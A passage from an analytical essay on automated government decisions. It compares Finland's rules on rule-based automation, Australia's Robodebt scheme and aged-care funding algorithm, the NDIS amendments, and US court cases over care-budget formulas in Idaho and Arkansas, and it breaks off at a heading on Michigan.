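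Parliament passed the legislation in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. Agencies had 18 months to make existing systems comply. Hirvonen (2023) noted while the bill was before parliament that it covered only rule-based, fully automated decisions.

### What Finnish software may decide

Under chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, *Administrative law*, 2003, unofficial English version), an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that a person has written in advance based on the applicable law.

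Vainio and Helin write that an official is needed, for example, to assess someone's personal situation, form an overall view, or evaluate extra information in an application. The last of these has much the same effect as the German text field. If an applicant adds an explanation that somebody has to weigh, the software can't decide the case alone.

The second route, in which an official makes the judgement and software completes the decision, allows partial automation even in cases that need judgement. A caseworker could decide that a claimant is living apart from his wife, which may take a tactful interview, and the program could then calculate his housing benefit. The calculation requires no judgement, but the exact sum it produces may rest on a doubtful finding.

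The decision letter must state that software made the decision. Finland's ordinary duty to give reasons still applies, so the letter must normally also state the facts that influenced the result and the provisions the authority applied. The program can easily list these because it has just used them to reach the result.

The person must also be able to ask the authority that made the decision to rectify any part of it, free of charge. The authority doesn't have to offer this if it granted what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. The person has 30 days to make the request, and the authority cannot automate its decision on it. The authority must treat the request as urgent and give reasons for its answer. A person who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a court.

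The authority generally can't implement a decision that is open to rectification until it is final. If a program halves a woman's home care while her earlier grant is still running, she could keep her hours while an official looks at her case. This is not guaranteed, because there are exceptions for other laws, for decisions that need immediate effect and for the public interest. Her position is still better than in Britain, where she may wait three months for an answer with no right to her old hours.

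Special legislation can weaken the rule that a person decides. Finnish Customs handles some requests for review automatically under the Customs Act, but it doesn't automate penalties.

### A named person behind every rule

The second part of the 2023 legislation addresses whose act an automated decision is. The amending act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), requires an authority to document its processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documents must show how the procedure avoids discrimination, investigates a case, hears the person and gives reasons. Vainio and Helin explain that these documents must always be in ordinary language, and that programmers write the code from them.

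An approver checks each document against the law, and the authority records the approver's name and the date. Before using the software, the authority must check that the procedure matches the documents, then issue and publish a deployment decision that states the legal grounds and names who made it. It must also name who is responsible for testing and who is responsible for errors found later. Other public employees who do this work are subject to the same criminal liability rules as officials, except for the penalty of dismissal.

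In Marta's case, somebody would have had to write a sentence such as "add up all wages that reach the claimant during the calendar month", and somebody else might have had to approve it. Both might have overlooked people paid every four weeks. But a lawyer is far more likely to notice the problem in that sentence than in a few lines of code, and Marta's own lawyer would have a written rule to challenge.

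If her request exposed the fault, the authority would have to correct the procedure without delay and document the error and its effects. That would protect later claimants. For people already refused, the act refers to the ordinary provisions on correcting decisions, under which an authority *may* reopen a decision on its own initiative within five years if it was based on a clear misapplication of the law. A conscientious office would search its records for everyone with thirteen paydays, but the law seems to allow an office to wait for them to complain.

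The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* describes a study by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the government was drafting the legislation. They conclude that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers. The rectification procedure partly supports this conclusion, because it starts only when the person notices that something is wrong. The authority must also monitor quality, but it chooses how thoroughly to do so. Vainio and Helin suggest spot checks and statistical methods.

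Parliament also removed a provision that would have had the Information Management Board, an independent authority, assess these procedures. A single agency can therefore write the rules, approve them, test them and decide to use them. Canada requires at least one expert reviewer at Level II and above. Finland has a named employee who could face personal consequences, which may make that person more careful than a reviewer would be, but the employee still works for the office that wants the software.

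Parliament's Administration Committee considered it necessary to tell people, when they start an application, that software might decide it and how they can have a person handle it instead. The committee thought this would be technically simple. Combined with rectification, this notice would let people turn to an official before and after the decision.

### What happens to learned models

Vainio and Helin say that, in practice, the test of case-by-case consideration rules out AI that learns. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, tells its customers that it doesn't use such AI for automated decisions.

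An office couldn't easily get round this by training a model and copying its patterns into a list. Suppose the model links being self-employed and moving often to a higher chance of refusal. An official could write "refuse if self-employed and moved three times in two years", which would be a rule written in advance by a person. But the rule must also come from the applicable law, and no benefit statute makes moving house a ground for refusal. In Finland, Owen, the plasterer with a fraud score of 87, could not lawfully lose his rent support just because a program matched him to other people.

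The exclusion of learned models has a drawback, because it also covers favourable decisions. Canada's visa triage software makes some positive eligibility findings on straightforward applications. A learned model that granted visas to obviously eligible visitors would harm none of them and would give officials more time for other applications. Under the Finnish rules, the model could only advise an official, so everyone would wait longer.

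In Finland, too, most of the risk shifts to systems that advise officials, which Chapter 8b doesn't restrict. If an official sees Owen's score on a screen and refuses him, the chapter doesn't apply, and neither do its requirements for notice and documented rules or its guarantee that a person will decide a rectification request. Other laws still require reasons and may provide an appeal. A Finnish office that wants to use a learned model therefore has the same incentive as a British one to add an official's signature, and perhaps a stronger incentive, because it can't lawfully use the model without that signature.

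### Judgement and harm are different things

The table compares the German and Finnish test with a rule based only on harm. The examples are simplified, and the German version assumes that a law permits automation in that field.

| Decision | Needs judgement? | Harm if wrong | Test based on judgement | Test based on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child benefit for a second child | No | Usually small and repayable | Software may decide | Software may decide |
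| Care hours from a fixed table | No | Severe | Software may decide | An official decides |
| A pitch at a Christmas market | Yes | Modest | An official decides | Software may decide |
| Deporting a parent of young children | Yes | Severe | An official decides | An official decides |

The two tests agree about the first and last rows. Those rows probably explain much of the appeal of limiting automation to cases that need no judgement, because serious decisions often require somebody to weigh a person's circumstances. In the third row, the judgement test wastes an official's time, a problem Bavaria's reform addresses.

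The second row contains the dangerous cases. If a regulation says that a certain set of answers gives 20 hours of care, the program that applies it exercises no judgement. Its refusal letter can be clear, but the woman still can't get out of bed. A formula that spreads a year's income evenly over every fortnight needs no judgement either, and Australia's use of one caused great harm. Human review may not help in such cases, because an official bound by the same regulation will also arrive at 20 hours.

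A legislature can also create cases that need no judgement, for example by replacing "the care a person needs" with a points table. This removes the legal obstacle to automation. It also makes outcomes more predictable and the reasons shorter, but people whose needs don't match the table get less care. Neither section 35a nor chapter 8b prevents this, since both apply to the underlying law as it stands.

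Where section 35a applies, German lawmakers can consider harm before a kind of decision is automated, because an authority needs a separate legal provision for each kind. They can refuse permission for deportations, for instance, even where the rules leave no discretion. The German rule for social benefits requires no such provision, so software could set care hours from a table unless something in the case called for an official. Finland's chapter 8b also gives a general permission. A Finnish authority must show that its rules are lawful, but it doesn't have to consider what happens to someone for whom a lawful rule works badly.

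## Australia: Robodebt and care assessments that staff could not override

Australia's government, unlike Finnish authorities, had no duty to trace every rule in its software to a statute when it began averaging people's incomes in 2015 to claim back welfare payments. The scheme, which the public called Robodebt, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. A royal commission condemned it in 2023, and the government promised reform. Then, in November 2025, an algorithm began setting older Australians' home-care funding, and staff could not change its results.

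### Twenty-six thousand dollars, divided by 26

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records used for Robodebt mostly gave annual totals. Software compared the annual total with the income the person had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the software divided the annual total evenly across the year's fortnights.

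Renee, an invented fruit packer, earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year, or 26,000 dollars in all. In the other 13 she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 200 dollars in that fortnight.

| In each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
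|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

Renee owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars. Centrelink also added a 10 percent penalty to many debts, which would bring hers to 5,720 dollars.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, and it can reveal a real overpayment if that person never reported the wages. But people mostly claim benefits when they have little or no work. Their income in those fortnights is usually below their average for the year, so the formula tended to produce false debts and seldom missed real ones.

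### How the errors stayed hidden

Centrelink first wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. Renee might well have confirmed the 26,000 dollars, since it was true. If she confirmed it without adding fortnightly figures, or never replied, the software averaged the total and produced a debt. If a notice had told her that the agency assumed she earned 1,000 dollars in a fortnight when she had no job, she would have seen the mistake immediately, just as a list of two paydays would have helped Marta. The notices didn't set out the calculation that way.

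Although the law required the government to show that a debt existed, in practice Renee had to disprove it with payslips that could be five or more years old, from employers that might have closed. Before Robodebt, an official who found a mismatch would normally have asked the employer for payroll records. That process was slow, and officials completed about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the automated scheme was starting about that many every week.

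Taking officials out also removed the people best placed to notice that the formula didn't work. The agency's figures didn't distinguish people who owed the money from people who paid because they couldn't find their payslips, and the agency counted both groups' payments as savings.

Some people appealed, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard benefit cases ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The agency generally accepted those rulings for the people concerned and didn't appeal, but it kept averaging income for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so later claimants' lawyers couldn't easily find them. Independent human review corrected individual cases, but the underlying fault, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, continued for two more years. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone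 could not support the debt of one woman, Deanna Amato.

When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars in debts from about 433,000 people. The average claim was a little over 4,000 dollars, which would not pay for much of a lawsuit. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of these people. Later accounts give rounder numbers. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) puts the number of people at 450,000 or more. An article by two University of Technology Sydney researchers, published by the university (2026), puts it at half a million and estimates that fixing the scheme eventually cost taxpayers about 2 billion dollars.

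### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. The commission also heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

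Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automation, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reprints both. Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, departments' websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and agencies should release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Recommendation 17.2 is for a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical side, fairness and ease of use.

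Publishing the rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer who read "divide annual income by 26" would have seen the problem. A clear path to review would have done less, because people already had one. Neither recommendation gives Renee an explanation of her own debt, since a website can only offer a general one, and neither imposes stricter duties for decisions that can do more harm. Both recommend only that the government consider a change, and it agreed to do that.

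The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. Its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) reports conversations with 46 interested parties and more than 40 submissions. In August 2025 the department said this feedback would inform the new framework. The old arrangements continued in the meantime. The department had found 46 provisions in primary legislation that let a computer make decisions, written piecemeal since 2001. Some included safeguards, but others did little more than give permission.

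The delay had consequences. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, list several failures in other automated programmes. In one, the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled people's income support. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies.)

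### The aged care tool

Support at Home, the federal home care programme for older people, began in November 2025. A human assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests. In a 2023 trial, the tests included scales for mobility, depression, incontinence and cognition.

A rules-based algorithm then sorts people into funding levels, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national auditor (ANAO), and a separate algorithm sets their priority. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels for ongoing care, each with its own quarterly budget, and three short-term ones, including one for people with three months or less to live. The ongoing levels were worth between 10,731 and 78,106 dollars a year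 when the programme started, according to *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a page by the care provider Trilogy Care.

Suppose Joan is 86, lives alone and has early dementia. She tells the assessor that she cooks for herself, and her daughter adds that she leaves the gas on. The assessor records this accurately and thinks Joan needs level 5, worth 39,697 dollars a year. The software puts her at level 3, worth 21,966. If an hour of care costs 100 dollars (an invented price), Joan gets about three and a half fewer hours of care a week than the assessor thinks she needs.

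Officials called assessment delegates formally approve the care and set its level. But *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law, shows that delegates had little discretion over the level. The Aged Care Act requires them to set levels by the methods in the rules, and for home support the method was the algorithm. The tool had an override function. Guidance issued the day before the programme began allowed staff to use it to recommend short-term care, or permanent residential care without ongoing support at home, but not to move somebody from level 3 to level 4.

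The government had created this legal obstacle itself. It could have written rules that allowed a delegate to depart from the result and give reasons. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the expert group that had worked on the tool's design, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that assessors had expected to be able to use their clinical judgement to override the result, but could not once the programme launched.

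Joan's case shows how poorly the label "assisted decision" can fit. A trained person meets her, spends time on her answers and shapes everything the software receives, but nobody who has met her can change the result the software calculates. In the Canadian or British examples, an official might countersign a decision without checking it properly, but in this system even an excellent official's countersignature would be no safeguard, because the official could not change the result.

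### Review that returns a case to the same software

A result like Joan's can be wrong because the assessor recorded an answer wrongly, for instance by believing what Joan said about cooking, or because the algorithm gives too little weight to early dementia even when every answer is right. Another assessment can fix the first mistake but not the second, because a careful assessor will enter the same answers and the software will return level 3 again. The official who could only rerun Marta's program had the same problem.

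The classification rules presumably bind a reviewer as well as the first delegate. If so, a reviewer who thought the level was wrong but could find no faulty answer could do nothing useful except order another assessment. A tribunal might not have been able to do more, since an Australian tribunal reviewing an official's decision normally applies the same law as the official. In that case, Joan could have applied for a review, and perhaps had a hearing, without reaching anyone who could give her level 5.

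iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in many cases, people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were assessed at a lower level than before. People who hear about this have a good reason not to ask for a reassessment.

Correcting a mistake through another assessment also takes more time than an override. An experienced delegate might need 20 minutes to override a result and write down the reason, while another assessment requires a visit from an assessor. In October 2025, by the ANAO's count, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Each repeat assessment for Joan makes someone else wait longer.

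The ban on overrides also tempts good assessors to cheat. An assessor who learns that a certain answer about memory moves people up to level 5 may start giving that answer whenever level 5 seems right. Joan would get her care, but the department uses assessment data to refine the algorithm, and the false answers would make it look as if the algorithm was placing people like her correctly.

### Complaints, and what they can prove

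By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their Support at Home assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS &amp; aged care*. A Senate inquiry soon afterwards heard that the number was 834. *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making*, a submission for a disability organisation (Wallace, 2026), put it at around 1,000 by June. These numbers don't measure how often the software was wrong, because some people ask for a review of a correct decision, and many who receive a wrong one never complain.

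Individual reports are more alarming but harder to weigh. HelloCare describes people in their nineties who were told after automated assessments that they could wait a year for care, and a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait. Nobody has shown that earlier care would have kept him alive, but ten months is a very long wait at 91, and an assessor who recognised this could not override the system.

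Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the more general criticism that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is partly right, because if an assessor used all 11 tests and each were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right together only 57 percent of the time. But assessors use only the tests they need, one wrong score may not change the level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's other point, which seems more serious, is that no study has measured how well the tool's results predict the services people later need, so neither the critics nor the department can say how accurate it is.

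### The department's defence

The department says that standard rules share out limited money consistently and fairly. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, also says the previous system incorrectly allocated 4 billion dollars. The department's argument has merit. If delegates could raise people's care levels out of sympathy, and 20,000 people moved from level 3 to level 4, the extra cost would be about 155 million dollars a year. With a fixed budget, other people would then wait longer for funding. Clients of generous assessors would also get more than clients of strict ones.

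However, the 4 billion dollar figure is for the old system, and nobody has produced a comparable one for the new system. A fixed algorithm also does not make the whole process consistent, because the department tells assessors to use clinical judgement when they fill in the tool. Two assessors may describe Joan differently, and the software will then calculate different funding for her. Requiring written reasons for each override, and checking assessors who override unusually often, would deal with much of the worry that they would be too generous.

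The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also cites the amount of data behind the algorithm, including the 2023 trial of about 22,000 assessments. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data and has released parts of that review. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments at first. It said a trial period with no direct effect on funding would be prudent, and it excluded from its review the question of whether the system would ever perform well enough to replace the human decision maker. It also noted that assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. That gap is worrying for someone with early dementia, but it doesn't prove that the final algorithm underrates people like Joan, since the department later drew on more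 than 200,000 further assessments.

### The Ombudsman's report and what followed

The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the decision and called for human oversight and accessible review. The findings came out on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably and that its public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, leaving it a "technological black box" without more transparency.

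That phrase usually describes a learned model, but here it describes a set of rules that a person could have read. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after launch, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The finding on 17.1 is damning, because Robodebt had shown why agencies should publish their rules. The finding on 17.2 is a little unfair, because one department could hardly set up an audit body for the whole government. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department had run the trials on older versions of the tool, under the previous law. The Ombudsman did not determine whether the algorithm's results were clinically right.

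The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first test seems workable, but the second is very loose because more care is in nearly everybody's interests, and a treasury official would be right to worry about it. The department merely noted the recommendation and pointed to an existing escalation process for complex cases. Liao had already explained in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that this process falls short of a full override.

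The government expects to open another review route in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances. This is an odd test, because people harmed by a common fault look less exceptional. If the algorithm underrates everyone with early dementia, Joan's circumstances are ordinary. An independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of 2027.

In mid-2026 the Senate passed a private member's bill under which classification tools must "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, but the bill has not become law. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil points out that an override doesn't repair the faulty software, though a record of the results that assessors keep overriding would be a good place to start looking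 for the fault. In early December 2026, a delegate still had no general power to move Joan to level 5.

### The disability insurance bill

During the aged care dispute, the government asked Parliament for wider powers to automate the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill went to a Senate committee for inquiry on 14 May 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026).

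The government described its plans as the use of computers for administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments, but the proposed law went much further. Brennan and colleagues, at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, point to a proposed section 59B(4), which would let the agency's chief executive automate actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. As far as they know, no Australian law had expressly allowed this before. Germany and Finland mostly reserve such decisions for people. Another clause would let the minister choose further provisions to automate through a legislative instrument, without a new act.

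Brennan and colleagues would allow software to exercise a discretion if the result clearly benefits the person, for example by approving an obvious claim at once. They object mainly to what happens after a bad decision. A more senior officer normally reviews important NDIS decisions internally. According to the article from UTS, the bill removed that review for automated decisions and let the chief executive intervene when they saw fit. The same article describes a similar power that replaced review in immigration, which officials use only in highly exceptional circumstances.

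The bill changed twice on its way through Parliament. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) summarises the amendments of 1 July. The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which leaves people little time to get a bad rule changed. An independent review in 2029 must examine, among other things, how the changes have affected people's rights of review and appeal.

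The amendments of 18 August are better. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then say whether it will recover the money and how it reached that decision. It can also waive debts under 500 dollars that would cost too much to collect. If Centrelink had had the same duty, it would have had to explain in writing why it thought Renee owed 5,200 dollars, and she would have had 28 days to tell an official that she was out of work at the time. As described, the duty applies whether software or an official raised the debt, so the agency can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the software's result. Participants still bear some of the old burden, because they must keep payment records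 for three years or find other evidence that they received the services.

The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed on 19 August. Neither of the government's summaries lists any cut to the power to automate discretionary judgements or any return of ordinary internal review, so that power and the removal of ordinary review both appear to have survived. A participant with a 600-dollar debt gets reasons and time to answer, but one who loses support worth fifty times as much through an automated decision may get a review only if the chief executive chooses to review the decision.

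### The framework and Chaney's bill

In July the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. The framework's stated purpose is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making. It has no published duties yet, including on explanation or review. In September the Attorney-General's spokesperson said that consultations were continuing, three years after the Royal Commission reported and more than a year and a half after the public consultation closed.

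Agencies have done little on their own in the meantime. The federal information commissioner's office reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and iTnews reports that only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Chaney's website describes all 23 as users of automation, but the research doesn't show this, since an agency may have the power and not use it. It is still a problem that the public can't tell which agencies do.

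Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September to fill the gap. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would set one standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to tell people when they had used automation and give them a right to fast, genuine review. High-risk decisions would also need oversight by a person who could override the result. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) presents the bill as a way to carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The government is unlikely to support the bill, which can't pass the lower house without government votes.

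| Measure | Explanation | Human review | Disclosure | Do duties rise with harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIS amendments, passed in August | Reasons for debts | Chief executive may intervene in automated decisions | Certain arrangements, seven days ahead | No |
| Attorney-General's framework, in development | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Chaney's bill, before Parliament | Notice that an agency used automation | Right to review for everyone; override for high-risk decisions | Public register | Yes, in one step |
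| Senate's aged care bill, not law | None in the main provision | Assessor's judgement comes first | None in the main provision | No, but it covers only aged care |

Chaney's bill is the only one of these that deliberately requires more of an agency when a decision can do more harm. It uses a single threshold, so its effect depends on who decides what counts as high-risk. A department that saw Robodebt as a way to tidy up small overpayments might have placed it below that threshold. According to its description, the bill would also tell people when automation is used, which is less than an individual explanation. If Renee had learned that a computer calculated her debt, she still wouldn't have known about the division by 26. Patricia Sparrow, who runs the ageing organisation COTA Australia, asked for more when she backed new safeguards. She wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision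 and be able to reach someone with authority to change it.

Disability groups propose a different rule for the NDIS. Their recommendations, as Wallace describes them, would ban automated decisions that refuse access, cut or suspend funding, or create a debt, and would require a person to review every adverse decision before it takes effect. This rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on an impact score, and it would have stopped Robodebt at the first notice. However, reviewing small refusals, such as a rejected 40-dollar taxi receipt, would be expensive. The rule would not help Joan by itself, because a person already handles her assessment but is not allowed to change the result.

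## United States: benefit cuts and fraud findings challenged in court

Years before Joan faced the same problem, disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas had their care set by software and could not reach anyone with the power to change it, so they sued their states. In Michigan, people also went to court over fraud findings that software had made against them. Michigan later re-examined its findings, and its figures allow a rare comparison between those that software made alone and those that an investigator had also handled.

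### Idaho: a sum without a reason

Idaho uses Medicaid money to let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each person gets a yearly budget that caps their services. An assessor visits, ticks boxes on a six-page form and enters the answers in a computer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the software starts with a fixed sum, the "constant", and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

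Before July 2011, the constant was $54,965.65. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare cut it by more than half when it began to count living situation, and it stopped counting whether a person needed help with mobility. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 percent, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The notices gave no reason. They mentioned an assessment and a file review, then stated "your individual budget is calculated to be" and a sum, according to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). People who asked how the department had reached the figure were told that the formula was a trade secret, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page of the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them.

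A person whose needs had not changed could not tell whether the assessor had ticked the wrong box or the department had changed the calculation. The department then offered to attach the whole calculation and the completed form, but the court rejected that notice too because it still didn't give the reason the budget had gone down. Marta could find her mistake in two payments and a limit, but a page of coefficients doesn't show someone what changed since last year.

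The lawsuit also revealed how the department had built the formula. It began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the remaining records, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the department's systems. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently leaving out the first discard.) The department replied that 733 was still enough for statistical significance, but a sample can be large enough and still be unrepresentative, and the department's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented.

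The department estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants an inadequate budget, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. It had once let people ask an official to reconsider their budgets, and officials raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. The reviewers therefore had real power to change budgets, but the state then abolished the procedure. The 62 percent figure isn't the formula's error rate, because people with reasonable budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

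The remaining review was much weaker. One of two programme managers looked at the file and could raise the budget only for "health and safety", a term nobody had defined. If she refused, she gave no reasons. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. A few points in the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not use it at the hearing, because a publisher held the copyright.

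### What the Idaho court required

In March 2016 the court weighed the *Mathews v. Eldridge* factors and held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. It gave the department 90 days to produce plans to:

- let people see the parts of the scoring booklet they needed and use them in an appeal;
- get a commitment from a competent person to help each participant before confirming a cut;
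- define "health and safety" and say what evidence would prove it;
- improve the formula and test it regularly.

The second plan deals with people who cannot read a notice or appeal without help, a problem that explanation duties usually ignore. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and a coordinator who worked with them testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. When a lawyer asked a programme manager how the department made sure that people with no one to help them could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

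The plaintiffs sued on 18 January 2012, and by 3 February the court had ordered their services restored. Under the later settlement, each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011 until a new system is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* puts the restored assistance at about $30 million a year.

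Idaho has never introduced the new system. The parties hoped to have one by 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose an assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled that hiding the manual throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic", and the publisher stopped working with the state. The group that had compared the options included the plaintiffs' own lawyers, but nobody in it seems to have asked beforehand whether participants could read the manual.

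In March 2025 the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt, although it acknowledged the department's serious efforts to comply. Judge Winmill, who had presided over the case for more than thirteen years, wrote in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole departments. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) says that the department has had to go back to "square one".

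### Arkansas: right result, narrow ground

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. Arkansas paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). Nurses had used their discretion in this way for about 17 years, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services replaced that discretion with an algorithm. A nurse still visited, but she now asked 286 questions, and the algorithm used the answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours.

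The recipients who sued alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Such a cut would leave someone on 56 hours with about 32. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of their lawyers, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. State officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours. The recipients replied that the state couldn't produce figures for either increases or cuts.

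Recipients did not at first know that an algorithm had caused the cuts. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas discovered this, and his team exposed the algorithm's flaws in court. He said in a news report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, that the calculation left out whether a patient had cerebral palsy or diabetes. A nurse who knew Ledgerwood would hardly have overlooked his cerebral palsy, but a nurse no longer set his hours.

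The state defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, whose discretion it considered open to favouritism. Recipients said there was no evidence of such bias. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design this kind of assessment, believes it distributes limited money better than individual judgement can. But he had recommended phasing in the cuts and letting people adjust the results, and he says Arkansas ignored him. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* that a federal Medicaid official later told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. The state might therefore have struggled to restore that discretion even if it had wanted to.

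On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled against the algorithm on grounds unrelated to cerebral palsy. He found that the state had not given proper public notice when it adopted the rule. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the notice had failed to describe the specific nature and significance of the change. The state could not use the algorithm on anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

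Inadequate notice is much easier to prove than bad statistics. The Idaho plaintiffs had to investigate the formula itself, and by 2016 the court had awarded them $400,234 in lawyers' fees. A proper notice might also have led a doctor to ask about cerebral palsy before the cuts began. But a court that objects only to the notice leaves the state free to adopt the same formula again. Arkansas quickly passed an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the order 5–2, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. The lawyer's account of the years from 2019, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, reports that the next system classified 30 percent of participants as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

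### Michigan: fraud without an investigator

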